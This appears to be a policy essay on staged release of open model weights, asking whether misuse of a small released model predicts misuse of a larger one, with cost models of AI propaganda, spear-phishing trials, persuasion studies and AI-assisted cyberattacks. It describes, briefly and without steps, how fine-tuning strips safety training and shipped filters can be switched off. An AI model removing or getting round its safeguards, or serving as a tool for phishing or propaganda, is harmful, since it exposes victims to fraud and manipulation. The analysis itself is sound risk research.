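# Does Misuse of a Small Released AI Model Predict Misuse of a Larger One?

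## How staged release of model weights works and what it assumes

In a staged release, a developer publishes a family of AI models from smallest to largest, pausing after each to see what people do with it. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes during 2019. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

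| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Size relative to the previous release | What OpenAI put out alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Code for generating text, and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | A technical report, and a legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
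| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times | A detector for text that GPT-2 had written |

(OpenAI's earliest posts give the first two sizes as 117 million and 345 million. They are the same models.)

OpenAI developed its staged release plan as it went along. In February it held back the full model because, as its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains, it feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and was unsure that it was right. It began using the name "staged release" only in May, a change of stance that MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes. OpenAI then said the stages were meant to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and "evaluate the impacts of release after each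 stage".

By August, OpenAI had said explicitly that findings about the smaller models would inform its decision about the largest one. It expected to publish that model within a few months, but wrote that a finding from one of its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change that. In November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, the company published the full model.

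### What a developer publishes

A language model is a neural network, a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the model makes a wrong prediction during training, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is a little better. (A few of a model's parameters are not strictly weights, but people discussing release use the two words interchangeably.) OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and whatever the model learned about grammar, news style or the plots of novels is stored in its weights. The code around the weights is short and fairly generic, so anyone who has the weights and a standard program to run them has a working copy of the model.

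Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model's weights, measured in arithmetic operations. Training a leading system takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Building one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs a tiny fraction of that, so publishing the weights lets people use a system they could never have paid to train.

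Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test questions, to find out what a model can do. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which requires a model to identify which noun in a sentence a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and more than 92% for people. A benchmark score is a proxy for the ability people care about, and some benchmarks are much closer proxies than others.

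Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews to produce a model that would write a review for a given star rating and product category. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training, and it can remove a model's safeguards as easily as it changes its prose style. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, note that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. They conclude that developers should judge a model with open weights by what a well-resourced outsider could turn it into. Its behaviour on the day of release is a poor guide to that. They add that running and fine-tuning the very largest models takes serious hardware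 and expertise, so the danger from those models comes mainly from actors who have both.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A company that runs a model on its own computers can undo a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served this way, and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this episode with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people download more than 3 million times a month from the online repository Hugging Face. OpenAI could take down its own copy, but it could not reliably stop people from using or sharing the others. Filters shipped with the model do not help much either, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

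Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public. This is the reason for staging. If publication were reversible, OpenAI could have released the 1.5-billion-parameter model in February and withdrawn it at the first sign of trouble. Staging keeps the decision about larger models open and limits the harm from an early mistake to what the small model can do.

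Weights that a developer withholds can leak. Stability AI planned in 2022 to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Other people can also build their own version of a withheld model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

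### Time to adapt and evidence to decide

A pause between releases can serve two different purposes. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer of open-weight models, describes stages as a way to "gather evidence and build resilience".

Staged release can build resilience by giving other people time to prepare. According to the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 first in the hope of gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company first gave selected security partners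 access in controlled environments. If defenders use those two weeks to fix flaws, the delay is worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about how attackers would behave.

Staged release is also meant to provide evidence about whether the next model is dangerous. The early stage serves as a test, which is useful only if its result could differ depending on whether the next model is dangerous. OpenAI's August 2019 statement treats the 774-million-parameter model as such a test. Misuse of it might stop the next release, and an absence of misuse would help to clear it. The doubt about whether small models predict the misuse of larger ones applies only to this evidence, so a critic can share it and still accept the arguments for giving people time to adapt.

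The phrase "staged release" now also covers staging *access* to a single model, which many developers do. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual form, in which trusted partners or the public first use the model through an interface that the developer hosts, and the developer releases the weights if it becomes confident that the risk is minimal. Thinking Machines Lab proposes a longer sequence that starts with limited access and moves to monitored general access, with hosted fine-tuning somewhere along the way and possibly open weights at the end. The model stays the same throughout, but once the weights are open, the developer can no longer monitor users or cut them off. In staging by size, the weights are open from the beginning and each stage releases a larger model. The two kinds of staging leave different things uncertain, so lessons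 from one do not automatically apply to the other.

OpenAI combined observation of misuse with direct testing. While the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, the company shared the larger ones with outside research partners, who could test them directly. Observed misuse of the earlier model was one of several considerations for the May release, which also included how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would replicate the work and how much demand there was for good uses. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's procedure, but it doesn't show that observed misuse belonged among the considerations.

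Developers still stage their releases without a rule for interpreting the results. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk, and staged release is one of the options for the yellow zone. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has published a framework that sets conditions for its future releases, including restrictions on opening weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab says it has yet to determine what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

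### The inference in three premises

Suppose that a developer publishes a small model, waits some months and sees no misuse, or next to none. Call this an uneventful stage. The developer concludes that the next and larger model will cause little misuse too. For the conclusion to follow, three things have to be true:

1. If people had misused the small model, the developer would have seen it.
2. Misuse grows gradually as models become more capable.
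3. The next model is not far from the last one in capability.

A little notation shows how they fit together. By the first premise, the true amount of misuse of the small model exceeds the observed amount by no more than some small quantity *e*, the cases that the developer missed. By the second, each extra unit of capability adds no more than some fixed amount of misuse, *L*. By the third, the two models are no more than *d* units of capability apart. It follows that

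misuse of the larger model ≤ observed misuse of the smaller model + *e* + *L* × *d*.

Suppose a developer has observed no cases of misuse, thinks it may have missed up to two, and believes that each extra point on some benchmark adds at most three. If the next model it releases scores four points higher, it can expect at most 0 + 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 cases. Only the zero comes from observation, and the rest of the sum comes from the premises. A developer that cannot put a figure on *e*, *L* and *d* therefore has no bound, however little misuse it observed in the early stage. The premises can also fail independently, so each needs to be examined separately.

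The first premise is doubtful for open weights. A company that hosts its model can look at how customers use it, but Casper and colleagues point out that the publisher of downloadable weights generally has no central point from which to monitor use. Some indirect signals remain. Tse and colleagues list abuse of comparable hosted models, modified versions that people post publicly and shared incident reports, but concede that these do not close the gap. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2019 that it could not be aware of all threats.

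The second premise is stronger than the claim that more capable models are more open to misuse, which almost nobody disputes. When OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version, it judged the risk to be higher than for the smallest model and substantially lower than for the largest. That ranking is very plausible, but it is compatible with any rising curve, and the inference requires a curve that rises without a jump. If a harmful task has a usefulness threshold, a level of capability below which a model is not worth using for it, then no fixed *L* holds across that threshold and the bound is uninformative.

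The November release shows one way to check the third premise. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of GPT-2, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to publish. Measuring the difference was better than assuming it, but OpenAI had measured only how believable readers found the text, and models that are close on one measure can be far apart on another. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the first large run on text. Comparing the two by base model size would therefore show no difference, yet GLM-5.3's scores on tests of exploiting security flaws more than doubled, and Z.ai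 wrote that cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected".

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. The full GPT-2 was only twice the size of the version before it, but more than twelve times the size of the version that OpenAI had thought safe to publish in February.

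## What it means for misuse to have a usefulness threshold

Whether misuse grows gradually as models become more capable depends on what counts as misuse, so this section separates four quantities. *Capability* is how well a model performs a task, which developers estimate with benchmarks. *Misuse usefulness* is how much the model helps someone carry out a harmful task, compared with what that person could do without it. *Adoption* is how many people use the model for that harmful task, and how often. *Harm* is the damage that results.

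A smooth rise in capability can make any of the other three jump. Usefulness jumps when partial success is worth nothing. For example, each new model may leave fewer errors in a piece of malicious code, but the attacker gains nothing until the code runs. Adoption jumps when a small change in usefulness reverses a decision. A criminal has no reason to use a model that loses a cent on every message, but has a reason to use a slightly better one for every message if it saves a cent each time.

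Harm can jump even if the number of attacks stays the same. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "target uplift" for an attacker's increased ability to reach larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, would do far more damage once its tools worked against hospitals as well as small shops.

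Murray and colleagues estimate the harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Harm can therefore grow quickly without any threshold. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the harm would be about five times as large. They estimate that AI increased the risk from seven of nine types of attack, and that no single factor accounted for most of the increase. They advise against relying on the exact figures, which come from the judgements of experts and of language models playing experts.

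### A cost model of propaganda

The clearest worked example of a usefulness threshold is Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), which calculates when a propagandist saves money by having a language model draft short social media posts. It extends a simpler comparison in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023).

Suppose that a propagandist pays employees *w* dollars an hour and that each of them writes *L* posts an hour. A post then costs *w*/*L*. With a language model, the employees review drafts instead, and get through them *α* times as fast as they could write. Each draft costs *w*/(*αL*) in wages plus *IC*, the inference cost, which is the cost of running the model to produce it. If only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the propagandist needs 1/*p* drafts on average for every post. Using the model is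 cheaper when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*.

Rearranging this gives the share of usable drafts that the propagandist needs:

*p* > 1/*α* + *IC*/(*w*/*L*).

Wages are so much larger than inference costs that the last term is small, and the condition is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. An employee who can review five drafts in the time it takes to write one post needs at least one draft in five to be usable.

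Musser puts the average cost of a human-written post at $0.44. If inference costs $0.01 per draft and a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, each draft costs $0.44/5 + $0.01 = $0.098. The model therefore breaks even when 0.098/0.44, or about 22%, of its drafts are usable. The next table shows what happens above and below that share.

| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable post | Compared with a human writer at $0.44 |
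|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.98 | More than twice the cost |
| 20% | $0.49 | 11% more expensive |
| 25% | $0.39 | 11% cheaper |
| 50% | $0.20 | 55% cheaper |
| 75% | $0.13 | 70% cheaper |
| 100% | $0.10 | 78% cheaper |

The cost per post falls smoothly, but the sensible decision changes abruptly somewhere between 20% and 25%. The table shows that improvements well above this threshold save much less. Going from 20% to 50% saves 29 cents a post, while going from 75% to 100% saves 3 cents.

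Because the inputs are uncertain, Musser drew 10,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. The average break-even share was about 25%, and 95% of the results fell between 12% and 51%. A model that produced usable posts 75% of the time would cut the cost of writing by just over two thirds, and a highly reliable one by up to 70%. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, a 75% model would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. In an experiment that imitated known propaganda, OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, wrote 18 articles, 16 of which were relevant to the intended thesis. By that loose standard, GPT-3 was already far past break-even.

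Publishing a model's weights changes this calculation by removing most of the fixed cost of obtaining a model. In one of Musser's scenarios, a propagandist can spend $600 fine-tuning an open model until 85% of its drafts are usable, or $4.6 million training a model whose drafts are all usable. Training saves money only after about 410 million posts. Almost nobody would post that much, so in practice a propagandist's options depend on which models other people have released.

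Once an open model has passed the threshold, safeguards on better models also become much less effective. If human writers were the only alternative, a company hosting a model with a 75% success rate could eliminate the propagandist's savings by detecting and banning enough accounts. If an open model with a 70% success rate exists, Musser estimates that the bans can cost the propagandist at most about $740,000, because beyond that point switching to the open model is cheaper.

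Several inputs are old. The wage and output figures come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations between 2014 and 2022. The values of *α*, from 2 to 10, come from studies of programmers using AI to complete code. The inference costs reflect early GPT-4 prices, but this matters little. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a whole personalised scam email at $0.002 to $0.004, within Musser's range for a short post. Even if running a model were free, the average break-even share would fall only from about 25% to about 20%.

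The assumption that a person reviews every post is the most outdated. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small models on ordinary hardware can produce coherent political messages in the voice of a chosen persona, and that software can evaluate them without human raters. If a propagandist uses no reviewers, the wage term disappears from the left side of the inequality, and the break-even share in the worked example drops from 22% to about 2%. Unusable drafts would then also be posted unless software caught them, but that would matter little in a campaign meant only to distract people.

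Propagandists have adopted generative AI, and some seem to have used open-weight models. According to *Generative propaganda*, a Russia-linked propaganda site published more disinformation after it started using AI, and its articles remained as persuasive as before in a survey experiment. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) finds that articles from CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of news-style websites that spreads fabricated stories, most probably came from models in Meta's open Llama 3 family.

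A threshold of 25% is specific to short posts. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a legitimate use, helping security teams sort and analyse alerts about possible attacks. Most of the set-ups it examined lost money, and the profitable ones used highly accurate models. Letting the most accurate models work autonomously brought the largest gain, raising the up-front spending that a team could expect to recoup, from about 10% of its normal operating costs to 80–90%. Removing the cost of correcting the model's errors raised it only to 20%. A task can therefore have one threshold at which a model is worth using under supervision and a higher one at which people trust it enough to stop supervising.

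### Other sources of thresholds

Besides cost, a threshold can arise when every step of a task must succeed. The chance of completing such a task is the product of the chances of completing each step, so it stays near zero until every step is fairly reliable. Murray and colleagues model cyberattacks this way, using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques to break each attack into stages.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial in which novices attempted a series of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Those with access to language models were no more likely to finish all the tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial provides little evidence about whether the models affected completion. The measurements of partial progress did show an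 effect, as novices with access needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells successfully and got further through the protocols.

Novices gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology questions, their accuracy rose from 5% to 28%. Finishing an experiment takes many more steps than answering such a question, and some of those steps require manual skill.

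Thresholds also arise where an attacker has to get past a reader, a filter or some other defence. Clumsy idioms and repeated text have often helped investigators identify propaganda accounts, and Musser expects language models to make fewer such mistakes. But more convincing text may be worse for some scammers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply.

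A model may also be useful only to experts until someone makes it easy to use. The technology for deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) existed for years before it became common in disinformation. Musser notes that AI-generated images became a more common tool only after the appearance of systems that produce a picture from a written description, and suggests that ease of use may influence propagandists more than capability does. Anyone can build a simpler interface around published weights, so a model could cross this threshold months after its release without any change to its weights.

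When a task has several thresholds, passing one of them may achieve nothing. Language models can write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, more cheaply than people can. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign of a surge in attacks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March of that year and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away free web domains. Something other than writing the emails was probably holding scammers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may have been adopting the technology gradually, in which case the effect would show up in later figures.

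### From one threshold to a population

Musser's inequality gives each propagandist a single break-even point, where the cheapest choice switches from writing everything by hand to using the model for everything. But propagandists differ in their wages, skills and standards, so their break-even points differ too, and a steadily improving model will pass them one after another.

Economists worked out the consequences of this for farm machinery. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, describes the mechanical reaper, which saved labour at harvest but was expensive to buy, so that it was worthwhile only on farms above a certain size. If *z\** is the break-even size and *F*(*z\**) is the share of farms smaller than that, the share of farms that should adopt the reaper is

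*D*(*z\**) = 1 − *F*(*z\**).

As reapers improved, the break-even size fell and more farms exceeded it. Each farmer made an all-or-nothing decision, but total adoption rose along a curve. Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, combined this model with the actual distribution of farm sizes and reproduced the S-shaped spread of the reaper between 1850 and 1870. The result depends on differences between adopters because, as David points out, identical firms would all adopt at the same time.

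Musser's figures can illustrate how steep such a curve might be. Musser drew values of *α* evenly between 2 and 10 to express uncertainty about a typical operation, but the same range could instead describe real differences among 1,000 operations. Ignoring the small inference cost, each operation breaks even at *p* = 1/*α*, so the share that would save money by using the model is (10 − 1/*p*)/8 for any *p* between 10% and 50%. The number of operations that would save money rises from zero at 10% to 250 at 12.5%, 625 at 20%, and all 1,000 at 50%.

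Because this curve has no jump, there is again a limit on how much misuse each unit of capability adds, which is the quantity *L* in the bound on misuse of a larger model. At its steepest, just above 10%, the curve adds about 125 operations for each percentage point. If a developer releases a model that produces usable posts 10% of the time, correctly observes that nobody is misusing it, and then releases one that produces them 20% of the time, the bound is 125 × 10 = 1,250 operations. That is more than the total number that exist, and the true figure would be 625. Differences between actors make the bound valid, but it is still too loose to be useful. A developer that had seen only models below 10% would also have had no data from which to estimate the slope.

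The curve becomes steeper as actors become more alike. If *α* ranged only from 4 to 6, the whole rise from no operations to all of them would happen between about 17% and 25%. But adoption usually takes time even after a technology becomes worthwhile. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, explain that people who cannot recover the cost of switching have reason to wait until the benefits clearly exceed it, and that some hear about a new technology later than others. Early adoption can therefore understate how many people already stand to gain.

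Sharing can let people use a technology even if they would never have broken even on their own. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers of reapers, and attribute the machine's rapid spread partly to local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaping services. Propaganda has a similar market, in which firms run campaigns for paying clients. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services. Clients need no skill with language models and no staff to review drafts, so one firm that breaks even can give all its clients access to the technology.

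## Misuse that needs volume and misuse that needs quality

*Volume-driven misuse* profits from cheap quantity and can work even when much of the output is poor. Musser's propagandist, for example, can throw away three of every four drafts and still save a little money. *Quality-gated misuse*, such as breaking into a server with malicious code, yields nothing until the output is good enough.

Asking whether a hundred poor outputs could do the job of one good one usually distinguishes misuse that needs volume from misuse that needs quality. Spam needs volume, since a sender who reaches a hundred times as many people can accept a far lower reply rate. A laboratory protocol needs quality, because a hundred protocols that each contain a wrong step can't replace a correct one.

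If each poor output has an independent chance *p* of doing the job, the chance that at least one of *n* outputs works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing a success. If *p* is zero, no number of attempts helps. The attempts may not be independent, since a model that misunderstands a piece of software may well misunderstand it in the same way a hundred times. The attacker must also be able to withstand the failures and recognise the success. Checking whether a program runs takes seconds, but checking a biological procedure can take weeks and use up materials.

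Whether misuse needs volume or quality depends on the task, the model and the attacker's goal, and several common cases involve both.

| Misuse | Would a hundred poor outputs replace one good one? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and bulk phishing | Yes, because each extra recipient is another chance of a reply | Volume-driven |
| Fake accounts | Mostly, because the accounts that platforms miss can carry on posting | Volume-driven |
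| Exploits for unknown flaws | No, unless some of the hundred have a real chance of working | Quality-gated |
| Help with dangerous biology | No, because each attempt takes skilled work and one wrong step can ruin it | Quality-gated |
| Tailored phishing | Yes for getting into an organisation, no for deceiving one chosen person | Mixed |
| Sexual deepfakes | No for making viewers believe an image, sometimes yes for humiliating the victim | Mixed |
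| Persuasion | Largely yes, once the text is coherent | Mixed |

Sexual deepfakes differ in how much quality they need because perpetrators want different things. Someone who wants viewers to believe a fake image is real needs realism, and ten crude fakes would only arouse suspicion. Someone who wants to humiliate or blackmail the victim may need little more than a recognisable face. Once an image generator can produce one convincing picture, a perpetrator can easily repeat the process for many victims, so a better generator can increase the number of people harmed as well as the harm to each.

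### Tailored phishing

Most phishing emails are sent in bulk. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) cites an industry estimate that spear phishing, emails written for a particular recipient, makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. An obvious reason it is rare is the time it takes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen et al., 2024), the researchers needed about 34 minutes per target to research someone online and write to them by hand, while their automated tool did both for about four cents.

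One study sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. Each person received one of four kinds of email at random, and the researchers counted who clicked the link. Czybik and colleagues ran a larger trial on the 7,741 staff of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. They used only open-weight models, run on their own machines, to search for each person's public information, write a profile and compose the tailored email.

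| Email | Clicks in the trial by Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in the trial by Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | not tested | 3.7% |
| Written by a specialist | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a model, then checked by a person | 56% | not tested |

The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. Heiding and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group, used leading hosted models, and had their specialist write a single email for the whole group. In the German trial, staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, and the specialist wrote 100 individual emails. The university had also set its spam filter to let every message through, so real attackers would probably do worse.

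Still, the German results show why tailored phishing is a mixed case. An attacker who wants access to any account at the university should prefer the worse emails. At three cents an email and a 10% click rate, each click costs about 30 cents. The specialist spent seven minutes on each email, so each click took nearly half an hour of skilled work. An attacker who wants one particular person should prefer the specialist, because sending the same target a hundred emails would arouse suspicion. Heiding and colleagues make the same exception for attacks such as the one on John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

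Volume-driven misuse also has a usefulness threshold, which the economic model in Heiding and colleagues' paper can be used to calculate. They value a successful attack at $136 and assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate borrowed from ordinary online marketing. An automated email that 53.8% of recipients click on is then worth

$136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 ≈ $1.72.

Each email costs 5 cents to generate and send, plus 9 cents for a minute of someone's time at an average Russian wage, which leaves a profit of $1.58. Building the tool costs about $16,120, so the attacker breaks even after about 10,200 emails. If only 10% of recipients clicked, as in the German trial, the profit would fall to about 18 cents an email, and breaking even would take about 90,000 emails. Below a click rate of about 4.4%, each email would lose money, so the attacker could not break even at any volume.

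These figures overstate the attacker's profit because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, but the general result holds. Quantity can make up for poor quality only if each output is worth more than it costs. If a small model's outputs don't meet that condition, its developer will see no more misuse of it than if the model were useless.

Fine-tuning can improve a weak model's emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the smaller open models often struggled to write well-structured emails, so they fine-tuned those models on example profiles and emails that GPT-4o had invented. They also found that the people with the most public information about them clicked only about half as often as the rest. One reason may be that the models used long profiles less well than short ones, in which case better models could improve on this result.

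### Persuasion

Fairly small models can already write persuasive messages, and extra size beyond that adds little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues. In a randomised survey of 25,982 people, they compared the opinions of those who read a message with the opinions of those who read none. A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points, and each doubling of the number of parameters added about 0.9 points. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models at the time, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion.

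To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored the messages from 0 to 3 for whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. On the fitted curve, models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. The leading models already scored 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer reliably predicted persuasion. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits the idea that a larger model adds little once messages make sense and argue for the right side.

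A developer that had tested only models scoring below 2 would therefore have seen no persuasion and had no reason to expect any. A developer that had tested a 7-billion-parameter model would have predicted quite well how persuasive a message from the largest models would be.

That prediction would have covered only written messages of 150 to 250 words. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models hold conversations with British adults, in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Using ten times as much training compute increased the shift by about 1.6 points, a modest gain.

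Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training scored 3.5 points apart. In another experiment, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would shift the user's opinion most, and sent that reply. This raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. They estimated that getting the same gain from scale would take nearly a hundred times the training compute.

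*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared leading models with people who persuade professionally or competitively, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

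The AI normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimate was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the conditions, this number predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

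The 2024 and 2026 results are compatible. The 2024 experiment limited every model to a couple of hundred words, so models that already wrote competently had little room to improve. A conversation removes that limit, and a fast model can then make many more claims. The models' individual claims do not seem to be much better than a good debater's. Persuasion in conversation therefore depends largely on volume, but this is the volume of claims within each conversation, not the number of conversations.

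It also affected behaviour. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with people who had talked about something else. But months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

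Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass campaigns, how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and propagandists cannot pay strangers to stay that long. They also did not test small models, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage a small, fast model would share. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study suggests that a small model could share much of that advantage.

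### Old weaknesses and cheap models

Hacking is the hardest kind of misuse to classify this way, because the part that causes most concern needs high-quality output. In an assessment of the period to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits for them. It also expected AI tools to increase the number of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed existing security fixes.

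On 24 November 2026 the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post reporting incidents across several sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says the post found that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which let a model carry out the steps of an attack largely by itself. Security teams had first built these tools to test their own defences. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

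Attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC attributed this largely to the frameworks being widely available alongside "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to hosted models. Attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

By the hundred-outputs test, this is volume-driven misuse. Suppose that one organisation in 500 has left a usable way in and that getting in is worth $1,000 to an attacker. An attempt on a randomly chosen organisation is then worth $2 on average. A person who spends $200 worth of time on each attempt would lose money on random targets. An agent that costs $1 an attempt would make a profit, and would still break even if it missed half of the openings. The figures are invented, but they show how an attacker with a mediocre model can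 profit from weaknesses that a skilled human attacker would not have had time to look for.

The attacker still needs a model that can operate the tools, keep track of what it has tried and recognise an opening. A model that cannot do these things will find nothing, however many targets it tries. These abilities are less demanding than discovering unknown flaws, and models can acquire them much earlier. A developer that tested only whether its model could discover unknown flaws would have correctly concluded that it could not, and would have missed the misuse that followed.

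The timing is consistent with a threshold but does not prove one. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to that summer's record number of software patches. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise starting that September. Cheap models may have become good enough around then, but the frameworks may also have spread, or victims may have been slow to report. The NCSC named both the frameworks and the models without separating their effects.

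Skill seems to have mattered less as the year went on. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had earlier linked the danger of mass exploitation to AI use "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record. By November the agency was describing cheap tools that anyone could run at scale.

A high volume of attacks can do harm without any new technique, by exhausting the people who respond to them. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms blame AI for the extra work, though others in the industry disagree.

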